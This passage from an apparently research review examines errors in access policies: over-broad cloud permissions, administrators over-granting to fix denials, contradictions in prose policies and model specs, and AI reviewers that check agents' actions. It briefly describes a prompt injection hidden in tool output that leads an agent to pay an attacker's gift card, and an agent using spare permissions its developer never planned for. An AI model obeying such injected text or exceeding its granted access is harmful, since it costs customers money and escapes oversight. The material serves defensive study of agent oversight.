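Ten applications used a bare "*", which permits every action on every AWS service. Each use adds thousands of actions to the count, so the average mostly reflects how often developers take this shortcut and how many actions AWS offers.

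The counting method also inflates the ratio of granted to needed permissions. A photo-management application had 18 functions, each with the same 29 permissions, and PrivLess recommended 22 for each. Yeboah-Duako and Datta counted the granted permissions once per function, for a total of 18 × 29 = 522, but they counted the 22 needed permissions only once. They therefore reported that the application had 24 times what it needed. Counting the needed permissions once per function as well gives 18 × 22 = 396, so the application had 1.3 times what it needed. The excess was seven face-recognition permissions per function, which no function used.

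The 47.7% figure, on the other hand, may be too low. PrivLess found no excess in about 41% of the applications with wildcards. Most of those wildcards covered all the actions of a service, and few applications are likely to need them all. The count also doesn't reflect how many files or databases each permission covers, so a permission to read every file counts the same as a permission to read one. In 354 applications, at least one permission applied to any resource in the account.

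A policy's error rate depends on which actions come up for review, so none of these figures measures it. A permission the code never uses causes no wrong decisions while the code runs as written, but it becomes dangerous when an attacker takes over the function. An AI agent could use a spare permission without an attacker, because it chooses its tool calls as it works and may try something its developer never planned. For the same reason, an automated list of the calls in an agent's code isn't enough to determine which permissions it needs.

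The sample consists of open-source projects, including templates like the five-function one, so companies' own systems may grant more or fewer excess permissions. Of the 789 applications in the study, 699 used a single policy for all their functions. Writing a separate policy for each function would have taken developers more work without making the application run any better.

### Granting too much to fix a denial

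People also create broad rules when they repair narrow ones. Xu and colleagues (2017), in *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?*, studied what administrators do when a system refuses access to someone who should have it. They define a correct fix as one that permits the expected access and keeps the rest of the protection in place. Their study comes closer to measuring policy errors than an audit against guidelines does, because each case includes the access that people wanted.

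*Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes* (Shen, Shan and Zhou, 2023) reports that administrators in one study fixed 38.1% of the problems by granting too much access. The study covered 486 cases, according to *From Paranoia to Compliance* (Busch, Klostermeyer and colleagues, 2026). The cases came from online forums and mailing lists, where people who ask for help have usually failed to solve the problem themselves, so the share could be lower for everyday fixes.

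Xu and colleagues attribute many of the bad fixes to trial and error, which they blame on a lack of useful feedback from the software. Shen and colleagues describe a case in which a user couldn't download a video from a file server. The server logged only "Permission Denied". The administrator tried letting everyone on the machine read and change the file, and removing the list that limited who could log in. Neither change addressed the cause, a separate setting that blocked files whose names matched a certain pattern.

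Shen and colleagues then tested whether better messages would help. They gave 32 administrators six problems each, in which a file server or a database wrongly refused a request. Half saw the software's original messages, and half saw messages with more information about the refusal, such as the missing permission or the setting responsible. The group with the original messages granted too much access in 27 of its 96 attempts, while the group with the better messages did so once.

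In one problem, a database user needed a single uncommon permission, which the original message didn't name. Some participants tried other permissions at random, and when those failed they granted everything. Eight of the 16 people with the original message gave the user all permissions on the table, including permission to delete its contents, compared with none of the 16 with the better message. Some of those who had granted everything later saw the better message and said that with it they would have granted only what was necessary.

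The experiment measured one cause of over-granting under controlled conditions. Participants had 30 minutes for each problem and no knowledge of a real organisation behind it. In practice, an administrator may fully understand the message and still not know who should have access.

### When the person fixing the rule doesn't know the policy

Implementers change the rules but usually don't decide the policy. In interviews with Bauer and colleagues, they said their greatest difficulty was knowing what changes to make and when. The researchers concluded that implementers often don't understand the intended policy well enough to apply least privilege.

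Six of the 13 interviewees described times when nobody had told them about staff changes that should have led to changes in access. A rule can become too broad this way without anyone editing it. If the refund desk's rule 4 named individual employees and the shop forgot to remove someone who had left, the reviewer would keep accepting that person's requests.

Implementers also resisted narrow exceptions because they were hard to remember and manage. Four of them tried to ban exceptions altogether. Ralf, a network administrator, gave each project group a shared folder that all its members could open. Sometimes two members wanted a folder the others couldn't see. Ralf would create one if they insisted, but he warned them he didn't want to do it repeatedly and said it became "an administrative nightmare". If the two gave up, the rest of the group could still open files they weren't meant to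 see.

In other cases, the system couldn't express the policy people wanted. Jerry ran a laboratory full of expensive equipment and allowed only a few staff to enter. In a fire, he would have trusted many more people to go in and shut the equipment down. His access system couldn't grant access only in emergencies, so any fixed list would be too short during a fire or too long the rest of the time.

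Kevin, who managed the doors of a university department, dealt with a similar problem by fitting keypads to the laboratory doors. When someone without a key or card called him at night, he could read out a code over the phone and change it the next day. But he had given the code to many maintenance and security workers, and anyone who had it could pass it on, so until he changed it he couldn't know who was able to get in.

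Bauer and colleagues cite their earlier research as evidence that such workarounds aren't inevitable. Strict rules had been hard to adjust with physical keys, so people shared the keys. When a more flexible system let people easily change access to their own rooms, they created policies that were less permissive and suited their needs better than keys had.

These findings suggest that strictly enforcing a rule that is too narrow can lead to one that is too broad. When people can't do their jobs, they complain, and an administrator has to fix the problem. In *Multiview*, Shen, Shan and Zhou describe the administrator's conflicting demands to restore access quickly and to let in no one else. Tools can suggest narrower fixes, but a hurried administrator may choose the change that is certain to stop the complaints. People who receive too much access rarely complain, and Shen and colleagues warn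 that the mistake can go unnoticed for months, until an attacker exploits it. Complaints therefore make policies more permissive, with no comparable pressure to tighten them.

This evidence comes from people managing servers and doors, so the effect may be larger or smaller with an AI reviewer. A reviewer that explains its denials could prevent much of the guesswork that Shen and colleagues observed. But one that checks every action and never makes an exception will enforce a narrow rule more consistently than a human clerk would, and so create more pressure to change the rule.

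At the refund desk, for example, an ordinary customer asks for a refund on a broken kettle bought ten days ago, and the reviewer denies it because no rule permits refunds to ordinary customers. Nobody had noticed the omission because human clerks used to approve such refunds without consulting the rules. After 30 complaints in one afternoon, a manager adds "Permit any refund" at the top of the list. The customers get their money, but the new rule also shadows rule 2, and the reviewer starts paying refunds on orders from years ago. The manager could have written "Permit any refund to an ordinary customer on an order up to 90 days old", but would first have had to work out which permission was missing and what limit the shop wanted.

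## Gaps and contradictions in policies written in prose

The refund desk's reviewer reads its rules from the top and denies anything that no rule permits. Prose has neither convention. Suppose the shop replaces the list with a paragraph from its staff handbook:

> Gold customers can always have a refund. We don't pay refunds to anyone suspected of fraud. Other customers can have a refund if they ask within a reasonable time. We refund the card that the customer paid with.

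Each of these requests runs into a different kind of fault.

| Fault | Request | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | A gold customer suspected of fraud wants a refund | The first sentence permits it and the second forbids it |
| Vagueness | An ordinary customer asks after 60 days | People could disagree about whether 60 days is reasonable |
| Silence | A customer wants to exchange a kettle for a toaster | No sentence covers exchanges |
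| Unstated assumption | A customer wants a refund the day after delivery but keeps the kettle | The third sentence permits it, because its author took for granted that customers send goods back |

In the numbered list, the order of the rules settled the first case. The order of sentences in a handbook doesn't show which one takes priority. Choosing the narrower rule doesn't help either, because some suspects aren't gold customers and most gold customers aren't suspects. The list also had a default, which would have denied the exchange. A clerk who found nothing about exchanges in the handbook might refuse, agree or ask a manager.

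In the first three cases, the handbook gives no single answer to compare with the intended policy, so the result depends on which reading the reviewer picks. But the text clearly permits a refund for the customer who keeps the kettle, and a literal reviewer will pay it every time.

Courts also have to apply unclear rules. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that legal systems limit differences in interpretation through canons, which guide how judges read a text, and through appeals. It finds no comparable protections in the methods companies use to train AI models on written principles.

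### Five contradictions in personnel rules

*CLASH* (Sami, Tang et al., 2026) searched for contradictions in policies that organisations use. It counts two clauses as contradictory if some situation falls under both and no course of action can satisfy both. By this definition, a generous leave policy for professors doesn't contradict a strict one for temporary staff, because no employee falls under both.

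They examined 43 personnel regulations and policies from the University of South Florida and 27 volumes of a US Defense Department manual on civilian staff. The manual's 750 pages contain 2,449 clauses, which make about 3 million possible pairs. Their system, CLASH, narrows the search in four steps:

1. A language model adds a sentence to each clause explaining what it does and whom it covers.
2. The model invents a clause that would contradict the original, and the system retrieves the 25 real clauses that are closest in meaning to the two together.
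3. A small model discards pairs with no plausible conflict.
4. Another model rereads each remaining pair along with the five clauses before and after each one.

Including the surrounding text is useful because policies often give a general rule in one sentence and an exception in the next. In a test on 100 documents from a local government, this cut one model's false alarms from 29 to 5.

Four models then voted on the results, and the researchers checked the shortlist against the original documents. They confirmed three contradictions at the university and two in the manual:

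- Two university policies require different forms for the same discrimination report.
- One university regulation denies employees without permanent status any right to challenge a dismissal, while another lets them challenge the wrongful application of a regulation.
- One university regulation requires employees to be "in pay status" to receive any pay increase, but also guarantees people returning from unpaid leave the mandatory increases they missed.
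- Two volumes of the manual set different performance requirements for a bonus.
- One volume ranks people on a re-employment list above military spouses, while another requires managers to select a military spouse who is among the best-qualified candidates.

These contradictions aren't equally serious. An employee could file both discrimination forms, and a sympathetic reader might treat the guarantee about missed pay increases as an exception. The hiring rules are harder to reconcile. If a manager proposed hiring someone from the re-employment list over a well-qualified military spouse, a reviewer could cite one volume to approve the decision and the other to block it.

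The search probably missed some contradictions. With GPT-5.1 as the final checker, CLASH found 76 of the 100 contradictions that the researchers had planted in the local-government documents to test it, and 43 of the 50 in the university's. In the local-government documents, the models caught at least 82% of the planted contradictions within a single document but at most 59% of those between two documents. The researchers confirmed no real contradictions in the local-government documents, but this is weak evidence that none exist.

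The planted contradictions can't show how often people write contradictory rules, and most other research has the same limitation. Sami and colleagues cite a review of 46 studies of conflicts in regulations, in which 87% of the conflicts were artificial.

### Contradiction rates in privacy policies

Privacy policies offer much larger samples because companies publish them. *PolicyLint* (Andow, Mahmud and colleagues, 2019) analysed 11,430 policies for Android apps and found contradictions in 14.2% of them. Its program extracts from each sentence who collects or shares which data, and with whom, then compares the results. It would flag a policy that promises not to collect personal information but elsewhere mentions collecting email addresses.

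In 2021, Bui and colleagues studied 23,100 Android apps using PurPliance, a program that also compares the purposes for which companies use data. They found contradictions in 18.14% of privacy policies. In their evaluation, 95% of the contradictions PurPliance reported were real, compared with 19% for an earlier method. But PurPliance found only half of the real contradictions, and the earlier method found a tenth. With error rates like these, the share of policies that a program flags could be far from the share that contain a contradiction.

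The choice of detector affects which contradictions are reported. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (Aryal, Saha and colleagues, July 2026) compared older programs with two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the privacy policies of ten popular apps. PolicyLint reported five contradictions, all in the policy of the clothing retailer Shein. The researchers judged all five to be false alarms, and a second program, designed to filter PolicyLint's results, also rejected them.

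The researchers ran each language model twice, once with a simple prompt and once with a detailed prompt that defined contradiction. The models reported an average of about 31 contradictions per run, but two of the researchers checked these and confirmed only 18 different ones across all four runs. GPT-5.2 reported 44 contradictions with the simple prompt, of which four were real (9.1% precision), and 19 with the detailed prompt, of which five were real (26.3%).

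Some false alarms came from superficial differences. With the simple prompt, a model flagged WhatsApp's policy for naming an Irish company as the provider for European users but directing privacy questions to an American one. Real contradictions could be easy to miss. TikTok's policy rules out sharing personal information for a type of targeted advertising, but a long sentence elsewhere allows sharing with business partners for purposes that include advertising. Only three of the 18 confirmed contradictions turned up in more than one run, so a single model and prompt would have missed most of them.

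Researchers also disagree about what counts as a contradiction. Brackin (2026), in *Privacy Washing*, looked for policies that make a promise but elsewhere describe practices that undermine it. "We do not sell your personal information" and "we disclose identifiers to advertising partners" can both be true, but a customer who read only the first would get the wrong impression. A panel of three language models decided which pairs of statements qualified.

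| Policies | What counted | Share with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 11,430 app policies (Andow and colleagues) | Statements about data that logically conflict, or that narrow an earlier statement | 14.2% |
| Policies from a study of 23,100 apps (Bui and colleagues) | Conflicts that also take the purpose of data use into account | 18.14% |
| 115 website policies from 2015 (Brackin) | Promises undermined by stated practices | 36.5%, or 40.9% in a second run |
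| 123 website policies from 2026 (Brackin) | The same | 12.2%, or 20.3% in a second run |

The second run used different models and kept pairs that the first had filtered out. No human expert checked the panel's verdicts in either run. Brackin warns against reading the first-run figures as evidence of improvement since 2015, because that run filtered the two sets of policies differently.

A contradiction rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how contradictions were defined and detected. Privacy policies also differ from the policies a reviewer would apply, because they mostly describe a company's practices to the public. A misleading promise in one may never affect whether an employee or AI agent is allowed to take an action.

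### Using disagreement to find faults

AI companies also write policies, called model specifications, that set out how their own models should behave. They use these documents to train and evaluate the models. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for faults in the specifications by looking for situations in which models behave differently from one another.

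The researchers took pairs of values from a list of 3,307 and asked language models to write requests that would bring each pair into conflict. In one request, the user wants a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely save 50% on IT costs, with no caveats. Here, following the user's instructions conflicts with business interests. The researchers generated more than 300,000 of these scenarios and collected answers from 12 models made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

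For each scenario, a language model wrote a scale from 0, for an answer that strongly opposes a value, to 6, for one that strongly favours it. It then scored all 12 answers on both values. The disagreement score is

D = max(SD₁, SD₂)

where SD₁ and SD₂ are the standard deviations of the scores for the two values. Zhang and colleagues treated a score of 1.5 or more as high disagreement. If six models score 1 on a value and six score 5, the standard deviation is 2, which counts as high. If eleven score 3 and one scores 6, it is only about 0.8, so a single unusual model isn't enough. More than 70,000 scenarios produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

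The method is based on the idea that a clear specification should push the models trained on it towards similar answers. If the text contradicts itself or doesn't cover a case, training gives the models inconsistent guidance and they may answer differently. However, the 12 models came from four companies with different aims, so their disagreement could have other causes.

Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a narrower test with five OpenAI models and OpenAI's published specification, the Model Spec. Three models, including one of the five being tested, read the whole document and judged by majority vote whether each answer complied. All five models' answers failed in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios and in 5.1% of those where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. When the researchers grouped scenarios by level of disagreement, the share where all five failed rose from 0.7% in the lowest group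 to 9.7% in the highest.

If five very different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that follows them. In one scenario, helping the user could break the safety rules, but refusing could break the instruction to "assume best intentions". Even so, at least one answer passed in about 90% of the scenarios with the most disagreement. Answers that the judges considered ambiguous also counted as failures. Because the researchers designed the scenarios to create conflicts, the percentages don't measure how often faults in the rules affect ordinary requests.

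The judges' own disagreements are more directly relevant to compliance reviewers, since each judge read the same policy and the same answer. Pairs of judges agreed on only 68% to 77% of answers. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied one. OpenAI's o3 found no violation because the curriculum contained nothing false. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet judged that leaving out well-established theories violated the requirement to be accurate. After reading examples, Zhang and colleagues attributed most of the disagreements to different interpretations rather than oversights. Newer models may misread less than these 2025 models, but they would still have to choose between two defensible readings.

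An experiment at Cisco gives stronger evidence that the wording itself can cause disagreement. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026), six models classified the same conversations under two versions of a content policy. One version defined harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime in a paragraph each. The other gave each category its own document with explicit decisions on borderline cases, and the one for harassment was over 300 lines long.

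With the short definitions, two models disagreed on 2 to 66 of every 1,000 conversations, depending on the models and the category. With the detailed documents, disagreement among the stronger models fell below 3 per 1,000, a reduction of up to 57-fold. The models and conversations stayed the same, so the difference came from the text.

People benefited less from the extra detail. In a separate test, three human annotators using the detailed document on non-violent crime did not all agree on 301 of every 1,000 conversations, compared with 84 for three language models. A policy long enough to settle most cases for a model may be too long for the people who are supposed to know what it requires.

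### Checking the text directly

Looking for disagreement between models can also miss faults in a policy. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) point out that models may all resolve a contradiction the same way, and that when they do differ, the cause may be their training or abilities. The researchers therefore checked the text of the Model Spec's August 2026 version instead of testing models' behaviour.

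They divided the document into 405 rules. Each rule i has a condition Pᵢ, which determines when it applies, and a requirement Qᵢ. Two rules are inconsistent if

∃s: Pᵢ(s) ∧ Pⱼ(s) ∧ UNSAT(Qᵢ(s), Qⱼ(s))

Two rules contradict each other if they have the same level of authority and there is a situation in which both apply but no behaviour satisfies both, even after accounting for exceptions and examples elsewhere in the document. The Model Spec assigns a level to each section, and the higher level takes priority in a conflict, but this doesn't help when two rules are on the same level. The refund handbook has no order of priority.

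For example, suppose a user submits code with a syntax error and asks the model to add explanatory comments and return only the code. One rule forbids changes the user didn't request, and another requires code that runs. The model can't follow both, because the code won't run unless it fixes an error the user didn't ask it to fix. It also can't explain the problem, because the user wants only code.

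Xie and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 check groups of related rules for inconsistencies. For each one it reported, the model had to describe a specific situation and explain why nothing else in the document resolved the conflict. It reported 13 inconsistencies, and two human reviewers confirmed five of them. The same model gave very different results under other methods.

| Method | Reported | Confirmed |
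|---|---|---|
| Whole document in one prompt | 16 | 0 |
| Whole document given to a programming agent | 9 | 0 |
| One section at a time, original text | 10 | 1 |
| One section at a time, extracted rules | 8 | 1 |
| Groups of related rules, no justification required | 221 | 3 |
| Groups of related rules, justification required | 13 | 5 |

Some of the five cases are more convincing than others. In one, a local law requires the model to leave out information and forbids it to mention the omission, while the Model Spec requires it to tell the user. In another, a parent who has put a child at risk asks to hear that she isn't a bad mother. One passage permits polite reassurance and another forbids flattery, but a model that withheld the reassurance would arguably break neither rule, because the first passage doesn't require it.

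### System prompts and instruction files

Companies and programmers also write prose instructions for individual AI agents. A system prompt contains the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user's request. *Arbiter* (Mason, 2026) divided Claude Code's 1,490-line system prompt into 56 blocks and compared those that covered the same subjects.

Mason identified 21 problems, including four direct contradictions. All four involved TodoWrite, a tool for keeping a task list. The general instructions were to "ALWAYS use" it, but the instructions for saving and submitting code were to "NEVER use TodoWrite". Mason argues that an agent submitting code must break one of these instructions. A person might instead treat the narrower instruction as an exception, as would a system that gives priority to the most specific rule. The prompt's wording doesn't show which reading is right.

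Another 13 problems were instructions repeated in two or three places with slightly different wording. The copies were consistent at the time, but a later edit to one could create a contradiction. Mason also asked several language models to note anything interesting in the system prompts of Claude Code and two other programming agents. The models produced 152 observations, but Mason kept no record of a person checking each one, so that number is not a count of faults.

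Software projects often include a file of instructions for AI agents. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa et al., 2026) examined 100 such files from popular open-source projects. A language model flagged 28 for conflicting instructions, and one of the researchers confirmed 16 of them. One file listed two different folders as the place for new components. According to Anthropic's documentation, quoted in the paper, Claude "may pick one arbitrarily" when two rules contradict each other.

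Conflicts were more common in long files. About 81% of files with confirmed conflicts had at least 200 lines, compared with 42% of all files. Longer files offer more chances for a conflict, just as longer firewall rule lists do. The 16% figure may be too low, because the researchers checked only the files the model had flagged. Most of these files cover programming conventions, where following the wrong instruction may cause little more than some rework.

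### Silence and unstated assumptions

None of these audits measures how often a policy lacks a rule for a case. An auditor can search for clauses that contradict each other or a word with no clear meaning, but a missing rule leaves nothing to search for. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026) describes this problem in the documents that define how networked devices communicate. People notice a missing case only when they think of the combination of circumstances that exposes it, and there are too many combinations to try them all. Unstated assumptions are at least as hard to find, because the text appears to cover the case and the author may not realize they assumed anything.

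The principles that companies use to train models may often be silent on which of two answers is better. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) sorts comparisons between two answers into consensus, where the relevant principles favour the same answer; conflict, where they favour different ones; and indifference, where none favours either. According to *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026), which summarises the results, a large share of the training examples involved conflict or indifference. Those principles are much broader than a refund policy, so the share could be smaller for a company's rules.

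Fixing a contradiction can also create a gap. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* notes that more specific principles conflict less often but may leave more cases undecided. The shop could change the first sentence of its handbook to "Gold customers who aren't suspected of fraud can have a refund within a year." That would remove the contradiction, but the handbook would no longer cover a gold customer whose kettle breaks after 13 months.

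## How AI reviewers check actions against a policy

Developers build AI reviewers in two main ways. In one design, a language model called a judge reads the policy text and decides whether each proposed action complies. In the other, a language model turns the text into formal rules in advance, and an ordinary program then applies those rules to each action. Researchers call this compiling the policy.

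Companies already offer both AI judges that read a written policy and tools that translate one into formal rules. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, is a judge that takes a developer's written policy and a piece of content and returns a classification with its reasoning. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks turn a document into formal logic and test a chatbot's answers against that logic. AWS also turns prose into the Cedar rules that check agents' tool calls.

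### One refund request, two reviewers

Suppose the refund desk gives its reviewer this policy:

> Customers can have a refund on orders up to 90 days old. Before paying refunds, the agent must tell the customer the amounts and get a clear yes.

A customer wants to return a kettle and a lamp that she ordered 12 days ago. The agent offers her $40 for the kettle and $25 for the lamp, and she answers "yes". The agent then proposes the two refunds one after the other. A judge would handle each refund in four steps:

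1. The surrounding software holds back the agent's tool call.
2. The software builds a prompt from the policy, the conversation and the order record.
3. The judge returns "permit" or "deny", usually with a reason.
4. The software makes the payment or sends the refusal back to the agent.

The $40 refund is easy to judge, because the order is recent and the customer has just agreed. For the $25 refund, the judge has to decide whether one "yes" covers both payments. The policy doesn't settle this, so one judge might permit the refund and another deny it.

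Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, describe a compiler that does most of the work before any customer arrives. It has four stages:

1. A program splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model proposes rules for each clause, choosing their conditions from a list that a person has prepared. It does this five times, and a rule needs a majority to survive.
3. A program looks for rules that can't work and repairs or rejects them.
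4. The program saves the remaining rules along with the sentences they came from.

The shop's policy might become two rules.

| Type | Action | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Refund | While the order is more than 90 days old |
| Precondition | Refund | Until the customer has confirmed |

When the agent proposes a refund, the enforcing program checks the order record and the customer's own messages, not the agent's claims, so the agent can't get a refund through by asserting that the customer agreed. The program permits the $40 refund and then deletes the confirmation, because NOMOS lets each "yes" authorise only one attempt. With no confirmation left, the program blocks the $25 refund and sends the agent the rule and its source sentence. The agent asks the customer again, the customer agrees, and the payment goes through.

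The program would treat every such request the same way because NOMOS's developers chose one reading for all cases, whereas a judge chooses a reading each time. But the program has no better information than the judge about what the shop wanted.

The two types of rule also differ when a fact is missing. If the order record has no date, the forbidden rule doesn't apply and can't stop the refund. If there is no record of a confirmation, the precondition blocks it. LEANGUARD, the proof-checked system built by Sankar and colleagues, denies the action in both cases. Its decision D depends on the context c, which contains the proposed call, trusted records and earlier events:

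D(c) = permit ⇔ (p₁(c) ∨ … ∨ pₖ(c)) ∧ (r₁(c) ∧ … ∧ rₘ(c)) ∧ ¬(f₁(c) ∨ … ∨ fₙ(c)) ∧ ErrorFree(c)

The p's are permits, the r's are requirements and the f's are prohibitions. LEANGUARD allows an action only if at least one permit holds, every requirement holds, no prohibition applies and the program could evaluate them all. If the order date is missing, the program can't evaluate them all, so LEANGUARD doesn't allow the action.

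Sankar and colleagues illustrate this with a retail exchange. A note hidden in a tool's output leads the agent to try to charge the price difference to an attacker's gift card. The customer hasn't confirmed the exchange and the card isn't on her account, so the call fails two requirements and LEANGUARD denies it. The agent then asks the customer, and LEANGUARD permits the corrected call.

### A judge compared with two people

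A judge can misread either the policy or the conversation. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, measured how often one judge agreed with people. They had trained a model to play a customer and provoke a flight-booking agent into breaking its 20 policies. Programs checked 16 of the policies. The judge assessed the other four, which require the agent to:

- mention premium options when they are available;
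- suggest a return flight when the customer might want one;
- get explicit confirmation before changing anything;
- keep internal pricing codes private.

The judge received the policy, the relevant part of the conversation and the tool records. It assessed exchanges afterward and could not block them, but otherwise did the same work as a reviewer.

Two people labelled 208 cases and disagreed about one. The table compares the judge's labels with theirs in the other 207.

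| | People found a violation | People found none |
|---|---|---|
| Judge found a violation | 38 | 121 |
| Judge found none | 4 | 44 |

The judge gave the same answer as the people in 82 cases, or 39.6%. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, adjusts for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The judge found violations in 159 cases and the people found them in 42, so

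pₑ = (159/207 × 42/207) + (48/207 × 165/207) ≈ 0.341

and κ = (0.396 − 0.341) / (1 − 0.341) ≈ 0.08. A kappa of 0 means agreement at the level of chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The two people's kappa was 0.985.

Most of the judge's errors were false alarms. It caught 38 of the 42 violations, but only 24% of the violations it reported were real. Its precision was 65% for premium options, 18% for internal pricing, 12% for return flights and zero for confirmations. The agent hardly ever changed a booking, so there was rarely anything to confirm. At the refund desk, a judge like this would stop most improper refunds, but also many proper ones.

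Running the judge twice wouldn't have revealed that it was often wrong. In an earlier test on 50 conversations, repeated runs gave the same label more than 90% of the time.

The judge also made more errors when training rewarded another model, the simulated customer, for violations the judge found. Under one training method, the judge's reports of missing confirmations rose from 133 to 302, and a program that checked the records verified none of these reports. Mishra and colleagues saw no such rise with another method.

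The result comes from one judge with one short prompt, on the four policies that most needed judgement. Both human labellers helped write the study, so they may have shared an understanding of the rules that the text doesn't convey. Each policy was only a sentence long. In Cisco's experiment with content policies, models agreed with one another more often when definitions were detailed, though models that agree with one another may still disagree with people.

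AI reviewers may do better when they don't have to work out the facts from a conversation. *ToolGuardian* compares three versions of one security policy: logical rules, hand-written code and a prompt for a language model. Each version received the same list of facts, such as whether a tool had used the network and whether the task allowed that. All three decided all 20 test cases correctly. The researchers designed the cases alongside the rules, so the result shows that all three versions implement the policy, but not how they would handle a case nobody had thought of.

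### Errors in compiled rules

Compiling a policy into rules also depends on a language model, which has to interpret the text once, when it proposes the rules. Yu and colleagues tested NOMOS on τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark that Sankar and colleagues also used. The model proposed 79 rules for the airline policy, and 29 (37%) had defects that would have stopped them from working properly. For the retail policy, 7 of 53 rules (13%) had such defects.

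One retail clause required the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every action until the customer was authenticated. This included the two look-ups that perform the authentication, so the agent could never have helped anyone. For the airline, the model required the customer's confirmation before the agent could even check a flight's status.

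NOMOS caught these defects by comparing each rule with a list of the available actions and their inputs. In a separate run without these checks, the compiler produced 14 airline rules, eight of which could never work. A more powerful model made some of the same mistakes. One of its rules would have blocked all 14 of the airline agent's actions until the customer was authenticated, but the airline system had no way to authenticate anyone.

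A rule can pass all these checks and still have the wrong meaning. A telecom company's policy required the agent to make sure a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The compiler produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. To catch such reversals, Yu and colleagues tested the rules on recorded conversations in which an agent had completed its task without a reviewer. The faulty rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests, so the test flagged it.

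The airline policy doesn't let basic economy passengers change flights, but a separate clause lets them change cabin. The agent uses the same action for both changes, and in another translation error, the compiled rule blocked that action entirely. Yu and colleagues identified four refusals of cabin changes that the policy permitted. They also compared the compiled rules with a hand-written set, but this could only find errors that the two sets didn't share. The comparison missed the error because the hand-written rules were just as strict about basic economy, and so supported all 228 of the airline refusals examined.

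### What counts as a violation

Despite these errors, the compiled rules greatly reduced the violations that Yu and colleagues measured. Without the rules, the airline agent, a fairly small model, broke the policy in 234 of the 353 calls that changed records (66.3%). With them, it broke the policy in 3 of 116 such calls (2.6%). The program refused another 226 attempts, but the agent completed at least as many tasks as before. In retail, the violation rate fell from 30.8% to 6.9%.

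These rates measure compliance with only parts of the policy. Yu and colleagues counted violations with a checker program that applied the hand-written set of 16 airline and 11 retail rules. They kept this set separate from the compiled rules because a system measured only against its own rules would look perfect. But if a clause is missing from both sets, NOMOS doesn't enforce it and the checker doesn't count violations of it. The compiler proposed rules from six of the airline policy's eight sections and eight of the retail policy's 12.

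A checker that omits just two policy clauses can miss many violations. With its original nine retail rules, the checker found violations in 3.3% of calls made under NOMOS. An audit then found that it had missed violations of two retail clauses: a refund to a card that was neither the original payment method nor a gift card, and exchanges of an item for itself. Yu and colleagues added a rule for each clause and recounted the same conversations, and the violation rate rose to 6.9%. NOMOS had let the missed calls through because its compiled rules covered neither clause.

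In the audit, Yu and colleagues gave 160 calls to a judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and asked whether each call complied with the clauses that the checker covered. The judge returned 159 verdicts, 77 of which differed from the checker's. The sample deliberately included many violations, so this isn't the rate of disagreement for ordinary calls. They then used the recorded conversations to find the causes of the disagreements.

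| Cause | Disagreements |
|---|---|
| The judge got a fact wrong | 30 |
| Whether one "yes" covers several actions | 24 |
| How the agent must present an action before the customer confirms | 19 |
| The checker missed a violation | 3 |
| Unresolved | 1 |

Some of the judge's factual errors were simple. The airline allows cancellations within 24 hours of booking, but the judge ruled out four cancellations of bookings made 23 hours earlier.

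The 24 disagreements about confirmation raise the same problem as the kettle and lamp examples. The airline policy requires the agent to list the details and obtain a "yes" before actions that update the database. The checker required a new confirmation for each action, while the judge accepted one for everything the agent had listed. Under the judge's reading, the violation rate without NOMOS is 36.8% instead of 66.3%, and the rate with NOMOS stays at 2.6%. About 104 of the original 353 calls therefore broke the policy under the checker's reading but complied under the judge's.

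Only the airline could settle which reading is right. If it wanted one confirmation to be enough for more than one action, NOMOS was refusing actions the airline would have allowed. The confirmation rule caused 61% of the refusals in the airline test, though only some of those involved a second action after a single "yes".

Yu and colleagues also built a judge that read the whole conversation before each call that changed a record. Agents reviewed by this judge completed 47.2% of airline tasks, compared with 47.6% under the compiled rules, a difference well within chance. The judge made conversations take 74% longer on average. When the judge ran on a local model, the agent completed only 16% of tasks in all five attempts, compared with 32% under the compiled rules. A judge's quality therefore depends heavily on the model it runs on, although a good judge can match compiled rules on some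 work. Yu and colleagues work at Corners, which has not released the NOMOS software, so outsiders can inspect its rules and results but can't rerun the compiler.

### What each system takes as given

A deterministic program gives the same answer whenever it receives the same rules and facts, but either can be wrong. *ToolGuardian* includes a second test that used the three versions of its policy to decide whether to admit 16 tools for agents to use. With the most detailed evidence, the logical rules rejected two of the eight harmless tools. One was an administrative tool whose source code showed that it could run other programs and capture the screen. The rules would reject it every time, even if an organisation needed it.

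LEANGUARD's proofs don't cover the translation from prose, and they depend on accurate records. One such record is whether the customer consented, which can require judging whether a free-form reply means "yes". In Sankar and colleagues' experiments, a separate language model simulated the confirmation screen and sometimes recorded consent incorrectly. So even a reviewer with proved rules can depend on a language model's reading of a conversation.

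NOMOS similarly relies on structured records. In a banking test, it allowed payments to people in the account's transaction history. Yu and colleagues warn that an attacker could send the customer a small payment, appear in that history and become an accepted recipient. Their tests didn't include this attack.

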